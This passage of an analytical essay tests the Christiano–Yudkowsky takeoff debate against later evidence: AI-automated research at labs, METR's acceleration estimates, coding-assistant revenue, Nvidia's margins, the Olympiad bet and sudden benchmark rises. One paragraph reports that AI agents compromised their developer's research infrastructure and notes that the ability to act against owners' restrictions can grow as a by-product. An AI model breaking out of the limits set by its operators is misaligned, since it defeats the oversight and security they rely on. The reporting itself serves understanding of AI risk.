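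Christiano and Yudkowsky also could not agree on what it meant for AI to be as fast as people. Christiano said that if AI made every part of the research twice as fast, his prediction would come true, and the next doubling might take six months. Yudkowsky asked whether slow journal editors could stop it from ever coming true. Christiano said he meant the output of the whole process, including its real bottlenecks, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers always held it back. Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested the amount of computing needed to do a fixed task, which Yudkowsky thought would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important.

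### Developers now compete to automate research

In 2021 Christiano predicted that AI companies would spend heavily on automating their own research, and by 2026 they were doing so openly. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that such a researcher was a few years away.

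The same month, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It introduced three measures, one of which is the share of the company's AI research and development that AI leads. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work that AI leads can also rise much faster than the rate of progress if AI takes over the routine parts first.

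In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of complex coding jobs on the software that runs finished models.

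These percentages have several weaknesses as measures of self-improvement. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate could fall as they grow more ambitious or rise if they learn which tasks to avoid. In the September study, an AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. A percentage also cannot double once it passes 50, so these figures could not follow Christiano's series of ever shorter doublings even if he was right.

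The amount of AI labour has risen sharply. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, having overtaken human working time only in the summer. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in August, and $2,400 by the November report. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast. For example, its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power.

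Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgment about what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article also describes a bottleneck of the kind Yudkowsky joked about. Claude was writing code faster than people could review it, so human review had begun to limit the pace.

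### How much faster AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made the most direct attempt to measure the effect on progress. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

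Its guess was that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. A summary by Globaia, a group that makes visualizations of global change, adds that most of this came from AI that assists researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. If that remains true, AI will speed up the improvements people already know how to look for, but people will still have to supply the key insights. That would favour Christiano's view, because many small gains make progress smoother, though a new model could still quickly gain the ability to make those contributions itself.

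Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, because experiments also need computing power and time. Anthropic estimated that it would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what the company had seen. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under control, guessed that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. METR's later finding fits Redwood's guess better, unless Anthropic's researchers had become far more productive in the meantime.

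Measurements so far show faster progress but no single leap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many tests rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. It dated the change to April 2024 and linked it to reasoning models and more training by trial and error. The pace roughly doubled in 2024 and again, at one company, in late 2025, which is what the early part of Christiano's series might look like. But the two changes were measured on different scales and had different causes, and two are too few to tell whether the next will come sooner.

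METR also tracks the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own, judged by how long they take a person, which allows a rough comparison with the race between self-improvers. The Next Web reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. If the time a system needs to reach an explosion halved every four months, it would take more than four years to fall from two years to two hours, so the two-year system would finish before the two-hour system existed. The first to finish would be a system that needs about six months. However, the ability to complete longer tasks is only one ingredient of self-improvement, and the comparison depends on the smooth curve that Yudkowsky rejects.

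### What rivals can see and what nobody is selling

Several rich companies are now competing to make AI better at improving AI, whereas strength at Go never drew such competition before AlphaGo. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that developers will be optimizing something other than AI's ability to improve AI.

But the competition takes place largely in private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is consistent with Anthropic believing it knows something useful that its rivals don't. METR also estimated that all developers together were progressing at 1.4 times the earlier pace, and Anthropic alone at 1.9 times on the same kind of index. METR suggested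 that quirks in the scores might explain the gap. If the gap is real, Anthropic's lead over the field grows each year by about half a year of progress at the earlier pace, without any jump.

Anthropic's safety rules set an early warning threshold for automated research, and even evaluators with this access could not say for certain whether the company's models had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Yudkowsky's question about the vertical axis still has no good answer, and this matters more as a system approaches a factor of 1.

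No company is trying to sell the other dangerous ability, which is acting against the restrictions an AI's owners set. This ability can still grow as a by-product, because the skills that make an agent good at fixing a company's software also help it break into that software. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training, brought it back with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

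Christiano would expect a warning like this one, from a system too weak to hide what it had done. Yudkowsky also allowed for such warnings, writing in 2021 that operators who saw them might back off and try to fix the system but would fail, and that somebody else would go ahead if those operators held back. On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing used to train Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, and researchers made up about 85 percent of the drop by training other models.

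## The forecasts of 2021 and 2022: coding assistants, Nvidia and the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky already knew the outcomes when they argued about bombs, apes and Go. Forecasts are a better test because nobody can adjust them afterwards. In late 2021 the two men looked for near-term questions on which they disagreed, but they found very few and argued about whose fault that was.

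### Who earns credit from a surprise

Yudkowsky had written that people who accepted Hanson's arguments were "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano objected that nobody can tell who was surprised unless people state their predictions beforehand. He offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology. He argued that Yudkowsky's view could not get credit for each surprising event if Yudkowsky had not used it to make predictions in advance.

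Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano would both forecast the next few years by extending the same straight trend lines. As he described their views, he expected business as usual until the world abruptly began to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth to continue until it ended the world smoothly. Christiano had said something similar in a September conversation (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), but added that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky could not later cite those years as support for his view. That is fair, but Christiano could not cite five uneventful years as support for his own view either.

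Christiano suggested a way to score his forecasts against Yudkowsky's. Suppose Yudkowsky gives some strange development a 20 percent chance and Christiano gives it 5 percent. If it doesn't happen, Christiano's forecast was better by a factor of 95/80, or about 1.2. If none of five such developments happens, his advantage grows to a factor of about 2.4. A single one happening would instead put Yudkowsky ahead by a factor of two.

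Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find questions to bet on. Yudkowsky named three things he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own: ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, world output doubling within four years, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect the salaries, and he didn't expect the training run until after people had dealt with the danger from AI. He gave a 25 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 10 percent a year for four consecutive years before 2045. But Yudkowsky, betting against this, could collect before 2045 only if the world was already so close to ending that four such years were impossible.

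They also disagreed about what to forecast. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, had plotted language models' scores on a standard text-prediction test and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with that score, and Yudkowsky agreed. He compared gradualists to someone who can extend a graph of brain size but can't say when humans will land on the Moon. Christiano said he was happy to forecast which jobs AI would do, how much people would pay for it, or its score on any benchmark, and that Yudkowsky should propose something else if he thought these were the wrong things to measure.

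Yudkowsky had a point about GPT-3, because nobody can tell from a smoothly improving score which abilities will appear when. But Christiano was offering to forecast the kind of practical consequence that Yudkowsky said such scores didn't capture.

### Coding assistants

OpenAI had released Codex, a model that turns written instructions into computer code, a month before the September conversation. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, and he expected its abilities to jump over the following years while others imitated it. Christiano called it a far better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful. This matched his view's prediction that developers build the first version somewhat before it would be a very big deal, and then gradually improve it.

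Christiano expected Codex to quickly reach a value of less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He said he might agree to a bet in which Christiano took the forecast curve and he took "literally anything else". Christiano wanted to bet on whether income would be above or below some figure, and they never agreed on terms.

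OpenAI withdrew the original Codex models in 2023 and reused the name for a different product in 2025, so it makes more sense to compare the forecast with coding assistants as a group. The table starts Christiano's curve at $10 million at the end of 2021, the top of his range. The actual figures are annualized from sales at the time.

| Date | Christiano's curve | Sales of leading products |
|---|---|---|
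| January 2024 | About $40 million | GitHub Copilot: 1.3 million paying subscribers, or at least $130 million at list prices |
| July 2024 | About $60 million | GitHub Copilot: over $200 million |
| November 2025 | About $150 million | Claude Code: $1 billion; Cursor: $1 billion |
| February 2026 | About $180 million | Claude Code: $2.5 billion; Cursor: $2 billion |

Microsoft's GitHub Copilot ran on Codex when it launched. The July 2024 figure comes from Microsoft's statement that Copilot was a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Anthropic announced the figures for Claude Code, its coding agent. Cursor is a code editor from the start-up Anysphere, and its February figure comes from Bloomberg.

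By February 2026, two products alone were earning $4.5 billion, about 25 times the figure on Christiano's curve for the whole group. The curve would not have reached that level until 2030. From the assumed start of $10 million, sales had grown a little more than fourfold a year, doubling about every six months instead of every year.

Many people made the same mistake later, with much better information. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most of whom expected very fast progress, forecast how AI would develop in 2025. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. But they expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Revenue from all products had grown 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed that it would double or triple.

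Growth this fast can still be gradual. Sales of the two products in the table rose from $2 billion to $4.5 billion in about three months. At the average pace since 2021, that gain would have taken six to seven months, so sales were a few months ahead of the trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts treats as a rare jump. Individual products rose more abruptly. Claude Code went from nothing to $1 billion a year within nine months of its first public preview. But before Claude Code, programmers were already paying for Cursor, a weaker version of the same service that ran largely on Anthropic's models.

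Christiano was therefore badly wrong about the rate but mostly right about the shape. This outcome is little evidence for a vague expectation that anything might happen, because stagnation would have fit that expectation equally well. Yudkowsky did say that if he bet on any product's income jumping, he would choose one in a lightly regulated industry, such as Codex, and this was a good guess about where AI would make money quickly.

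Revenue is also a weak guide to how smoothly capability rose. Christiano noted that programmers take time to adopt a new tool, which would hide a jump in what it can do. Yudkowsky added that competing sellers' revenue may be much less than their products are worth to buyers, and may change little as the technology improves. He worried that both effects would make a bet on revenue unfair to him.

### Nvidia's markup

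Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI. In September 2021 Christiano believed that Nvidia sold them for about ten times what they cost to make. He thought Google's own AI chips were roughly as good, so he expected Nvidia's lead to disappear and competition to reduce the markup. He thought Nvidia's shares might do well in a general AI boom but would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI.

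Yudkowsky remarked that such a large markup didn't look like the world Christiano described, where rivals rush in wherever there is money to make. Christiano answered that Nvidia had not sold many chips, especially for anything other than games, so its lead had not been worth much. He had already made this bet with his own money over the previous year and lost, because his semiconductor shares rose 50 percent while Nvidia's rose 70 percent. He said he liked the bet even more for the next year, and suggested comparing Nvidia with TSMC, which manufactures its chips. Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own, but said readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market.

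Changes in Nvidia's markup appear in its accounts as changes in gross margin, the share of sales left after paying to make the products. At a margin of 75 percent, Nvidia sells its products for four times what they cost to make.

| Year ending in January | Nvidia's sales | Gross margin | Price divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $27 billion | 65% | 2.9 |
| 2023 | $27 billion | 57% | 2.3 |
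| 2024 | $61 billion | 73% | 3.7 |
| 2025 | $130 billion | 75% | 4.0 |
| 2026 | $216 billion | 71% | 3.5 |

These figures cover the whole company, including cheaper chips for games, so they are lower than Christiano's tenfold estimate for AI chips. Part of the rise after 2023 came from AI chips becoming a larger share of sales. Even so, the margin was higher in early 2026 than when Christiano made his forecast, and sales were eight times as large. In 2024 the bank Mizuho estimated Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at between 70 and 95 percent. Its share of all AI computing is lower, because Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres.

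How well Christiano's forecast about shares did depends on the period it covered, and Yudkowsky got no clear answer when he asked about that. In the year after the conversation, Nvidia's shares fell by about 40 percent and TSMC's by about a third, so Christiano was narrowly ahead. But by the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares were worth more than eight times their September 2021 price. TSMC's had risen to about two and a half times their price at that time, and those of Google's parent company and the rival chip designer AMD had roughly doubled. Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, came much closer to Nvidia, at about seven times.

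Christiano's explanation for Nvidia's lead implied that the lead would shrink once there was more profit to compete for. Nvidia kept its lead even as its yearly profit rose from about $10 billion to about $120 billion in four years. AMD began selling a serious competitor in late 2023, and in October 2025 Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's chips. But programmers had spent more than a decade writing software for Nvidia's chips, so switching was expensive. Demand also rose so fast that buyers took almost every chip that any company could make. In a shortage, a competitor can sell all its chips without forcing Nvidia to lower its prices.

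This is evidence that several rich competitors may need more than four years to overtake a leader, even when they know exactly what they are trying to build. It is a serious reason to doubt that rivals would match a leading AI developer within months, though software is much easier to copy than a chip and its supply chain.

Nvidia kept its lead and profited from it while its products improved at a fairly steady pace, without a sudden jump. Its main AI chips of 2022 and 2024 each did two to three times as many calculations per second as the generation released about two years earlier. Nvidia had a strong reason to keep selling its best chips because it makes its money from customers. An AI developer with a similar lead could instead keep its best system to itself and use it for research.

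### The terms of the Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high-school students. They attempt six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and each problem is worth seven points. Contestants write full proofs, so guessing the answer earns little. In 2021, researchers regarded a gold medal as a "grand challenge" for AI.

Yudkowsky suspected that AI could become much better at proving theorems if more people worked on it. He thought the field might be missing a technique, as computer Go had been until neural networks were combined with tree search. He said he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines in 2023 and a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano, who had competed in the Olympiad, first said that the challenge was significantly more than five years away. He put the probability of a gold in 2024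 at around 1 percent, and of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4 percent.

Barnett then mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave the challenge an 8 percent chance of being met by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that the chance was at least 16 percent. Christiano looked up old problems and medal thresholds, found that solving four problems was sometimes enough for gold, and raised his estimate to 8 percent.

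Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within the human time limits. He and Yudkowsky staked their reputations, but no money, on the contests from 2022 to 2025. Separately, Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, while Yudkowsky gave no figure. The hardest problem was normally problem 6, but Christiano would use problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

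Christiano also wrote down what he would conclude from a gold medal:

- His probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 might rise from 25 to 40 percent.
- His probability of a hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt one, might rise from 30 to 50 percent. He would think it more likely that takeoff depended on engineering effort and social facts than on a slow, smooth increase in scale.
- He would give some credit to Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

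Each of the two shifts in probability roughly doubles the odds. Christiano said he would change his mind somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems. He added that the result would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend. A gold medal is therefore limited evidence about the argument from competition, just as AlphaGo is limited evidence because few people were working on Go.

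### Silver, then gold

In July 2024 DeepMind announced that two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems in that year's Olympiad. Their 28 points would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold, though some solutions took far longer than the contest allows. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, an approach close to what Yudkowsky had imagined. It solved problem 6, but Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The systems solved neither problem 3 nor the other combinatorics problem, and Christiano had thought combinatorics would be the hardest type for machines.

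A few days before the 2025 contest, traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, gave AI a 45 percent chance of gold. Christiano wrote there that in judging the result he would give no partial credit and would not let a company report the best of a hundred full-length attempts. He also wrote that public AI progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought his very low early estimates were a classic case of an expert overestimating the difficulty of tasks in his own field.

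OpenAI announced its result on the International Mathematical Olympiad on 19 July 2025. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that an experimental language model had worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. The model solved the first five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Google announced its own gold two days later. Its system solved the same five problems and got the same score, as Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

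Yudkowsky had won. According to a comment on Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result. Christiano's other forecast held, because no AI solved the problem that counted as hardest in any of the four years.

Christiano had been most worried about a traditional theorem-proving program that got lucky in a year with a low threshold, but the gold came from language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English. In *thebayesian's shortform* (2025), an online commentator found Google's medal unsurprising, because the problems were unusually easy and the previous year's specialized systems might also have won gold, but was surprised that ordinary reasoning models could do it in the way OpenAI described.

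### How much new ability the medals showed

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were mostly a sign of greater reliability. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

| Problem | Subject | Rating | What the OpenAI and Google systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Used paragraphs of algebra where a person needs one observation |
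| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through a long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Followed the usual human approach |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Followed the usual human approach |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Followed the usual human approach |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

Chen rated five of the six problems 25 or less, which had happened only once before since 2000. AI had already solved harder problems, with AlphaProof solving one rated 40 in 2024 and Google's Deep Think solving one rated 30 from the US national contest by May 2025. Problem 6 was one of only three since 2000 that Chen rated as high as 50. The contest therefore had five problems that AI could already solve, one far harder than any it had solved, and none in between.

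Other systems were close behind. The publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 when given several attempts, and a UCLA professor got it to the full gold-medal score by adding software around the model, without further training. The start-up Harmonic solved the same five problems with formal proofs that a computer can check. No developer had jumped far ahead of the others, as one would expect if competition rules out sudden jumps.

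Epoch AI credits the systems with a real gain. Each could submit only one answer to each problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. That reliability matters in any field where people can recognize good work but a computer cannot easily check it.

Yudkowsky's win is not weakened by the easy set of problems, because Christiano had allowed for one. When discussing the bet, he wrote that one of four contests was fairly likely to be quite easy, and that this possibility accounted for most of the chance of a gold. The contest also did not show that progress was slowing. Its problems gave AI little chance to show new abilities, and sixteen months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

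### A factor of two

A forecaster deserves credit in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened. Yudkowsky gave the gold medal a 16 percent chance and Christiano gave it 8 percent, so the result should double the odds that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster on such questions. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67 percent. Someone who was 80 percent confident in Christiano, or four to one, should still favour him, but only by two to one, or 67 percent.

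If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. He described the stakes as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold and an eighth of a bit for himself if none did. He invited Yudkowsky to state a higher probability in advance, which would have let Yudkowsky gain more, then settled on treating "at least 16 percent" as exactly 16. Had Christiano kept his early estimate of 4 percent, Yudkowsky would have gained a factor of four.

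One commenter thought a factor of two was far too much, because neither man had spent much effort on the question, and would have shifted the odds by about 5 percent. Christiano largely agreed. He kept the rule as a natural way to score forecasts, but moved his example of doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much. The bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking about one contest. Both had put the chance of gold below 50 percent, and Christiano thought they were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

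## Sudden rises on contested AI benchmarks

The Olympiad bet is weak evidence about fields with many competitors, because few developers had invested in proving theorems. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models, are better evidence. AI companies quote their scores on the best-known benchmarks whenever they release a model, so several rich competitors try to raise the same scores. Some of those scores have risen from almost zero to almost perfect within a year.

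### Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers until it reached 13 billion parameters.

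Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer's team measured how far GPT-3's sums were from the correct answers, its arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

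The effect is easy to calculate for a model that has the same chance of getting each digit of an answer right and gets credit only if every digit is right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole 5-digit answer right | Whole 20-digit answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

On long answers, the score barely moves as per-digit accuracy rises from 50 to 80 percent, then climbs to 82 percent as per-digit accuracy improves further. Anyone who measured per-digit accuracy could have predicted this. But people who need the whole answer still experience a jump, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one bad line may not run. Scoring only whole answers therefore makes gradual improvement look sudden, though it sometimes shows quite accurately when the model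 became useful.

Later studies supported both sides. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models do no better than chance on some tasks until their error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit. The same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly emergent abilities improved along smooth curves that could be forecast from weaker models. Charlie Snell and colleagues got some warning of when an ability would emerge by training small models on the task itself, which made the ability appear earlier. All three studies compared models built in broadly similar ways, so they provide little evidence of what a new idea could do.

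### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1 percent to about 80

The steepest recent rise came on a test meant to measure how well a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced small puzzle games without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and must experiment to find out what each move does and what the goal is. The games need no language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. This makes ARC-AGI-3 closer than most benchmarks to a test of general capability, though it covers only one kind of task.

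A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person seeing the game for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) puts the best verified score at 0.51 percent when the test appeared in March 2026. The later records come from ARC Prize's own posts, including *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2's November score at 79 percent, while *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at 81.2 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent about a week later.

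All these scores are from ARC Prize's standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The last column compares each score's odds with those of the previous record. The odds are the score, treated as the chance of success, divided by the chance of failure.

| Date in 2026 | Record holder | Score | Odds compared with the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
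| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 3 times |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 5.5 times |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 5.1 times |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 3.9 times |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79–81% | 2.2–2.6 times |

Odds are more informative here because a score cannot go above 100 percent. Suppose a model starts at 1 percent and each new version doubles its odds. The score goes to 2, 4, 7.5, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84 and 91 percent. Every version improves the odds by the same factor, but the first gains one point, the seventh gains 17, and the last gains seven. Steady improvement therefore produces an S-shaped curve whenever a test has a maximum score and most of its tasks are moderately difficult. The Elo ratings of Go programs avoid this because a fixed lead in points always multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor.

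GPT-6 Astra made the biggest gain in points, 32, but GPT-5.6 Sol made the biggest gain in odds while adding only about six points. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43 percent in the spring. Among OpenAI's own models, the odds rose by a similar factor at each step, about 20 from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and about 20 again from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

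The scoring formula makes the curve even steeper. It squares the ratio of human actions to the model's actions, so a model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. If each release finished every level with half as many actions as the one before, starting from 16 times the human number, scores would go from 0.4 to 1.6, 6, 25 and 100 percent. The actual records were 0.5, 1.5, 8, 30 and 63 percent. The resemblance is partly coincidence, since the early models failed most levels instead of finishing them with extra actions.

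The size of Claude Opus 5's jump depends on how it is measured. Its odds were five times those of the previous record, set 15 days earlier. From March to 9 July the odds had doubled about every 26 days, and at that pace the gain would have taken 62 days, so Opus 5 was nearly seven weeks ahead of trend. Measured in raw points, it was about ten months ahead. On a straight line from 2020 to July 2026, assuming GPT-3 would have scored zero in 2020, the jump was equivalent to more than 17 years.

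The shortest estimate is the most reasonable because it allows for the ceiling and uses the period in which developers were trying to raise the score. But that period is only three and a half months, which is very short for a trend. ARC Prize also changed the test's instructions when it tested Opus 4.8 and did not retest earlier models, which makes the early scores harder to compare with later ones. Some intermediate results are also missing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, but ARC Prize's *Results* gives no ARC-AGI-3 score for it. A score for Fable 5 might well have filled part of the gap below Opus 5.

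Scores on the first ARC test had made a more famous leap in December 2024. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), François Chollet, who devised the tests, called OpenAI's o3 a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". Language models had taken four years to go from 0 to 5 percent, and o3 scored 75.7 percent. At that earlier rate, the gain would have taken more than 50 years. But OpenAI's o1 had already reached about 32 percent, and specialized programs in a public contest had passed 50 percent the month before. The leap from the best ordinary model was still large, though big developers had mostly ignored the test until that year.

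### The same model with better software

Some of the largest gains on ARC-AGI-3 required no new model. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described running GPT-5.6 Sol with one setting that let it keep its earlier reasoning and another that summarized old material instead of cutting it off. On the standard setup, the model had lost its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. ARC Prize replied that it excludes individual companies' settings from its official scores to keep the comparison fair.

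Zeng and colleagues went further with software that made a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13 percent on the public games, and Zeng and colleagues reported 95 percent with this software. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the team reran games with low scores and kept the better result, so the comparison overstates the software's benefit. Even so, a small group had found a large gain that the model's developer had missed.

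Yudkowsky expects overnight gains like this one. Christiano would answer that the benchmark was only four months old. Large companies did absorb this one quickly. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules by itself and invented a shorthand for planning moves. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

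Astra's 99.9 percent, scored with OpenAI's preferred setup, was widely reported beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard setup, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. With OpenAI's setup and no extended reasoning, Astra still scored 96.7 percent. Determining whether a score jumped requires keeping the surrounding software the same.

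It is also unclear how far the gains extend beyond these games. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 gained much less on Witness, a similar set of private puzzles, and that people disagreed about how general its improvement was.

### Famous theorems and a simulated break-in

By 2026 mathematics was a main area of competition among leading AI developers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* tracks scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test run by Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026, GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent in June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 percent in September. Opus 4.5 is a low starting point, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored 31 percent in January on an earlier version of the problems.

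Models then began to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 5 October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation, based on a proof by an unreleased Anthropic model, of two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The next day OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one of its unreleased models, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November. On 2 December Anthropic published Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, an old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Faisal also mentions a proof from OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids.

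This felt like a leap to mathematicians, and a count of famous problems solved by AI would show one. That count is all-or-nothing, like the sums in the table above, because a proof with one fatal gap leaves the problem open. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made publishable progress on roughly 9 percent of them. That score is near the foot of an S-shaped curve. Signs had also appeared in the summer, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks.

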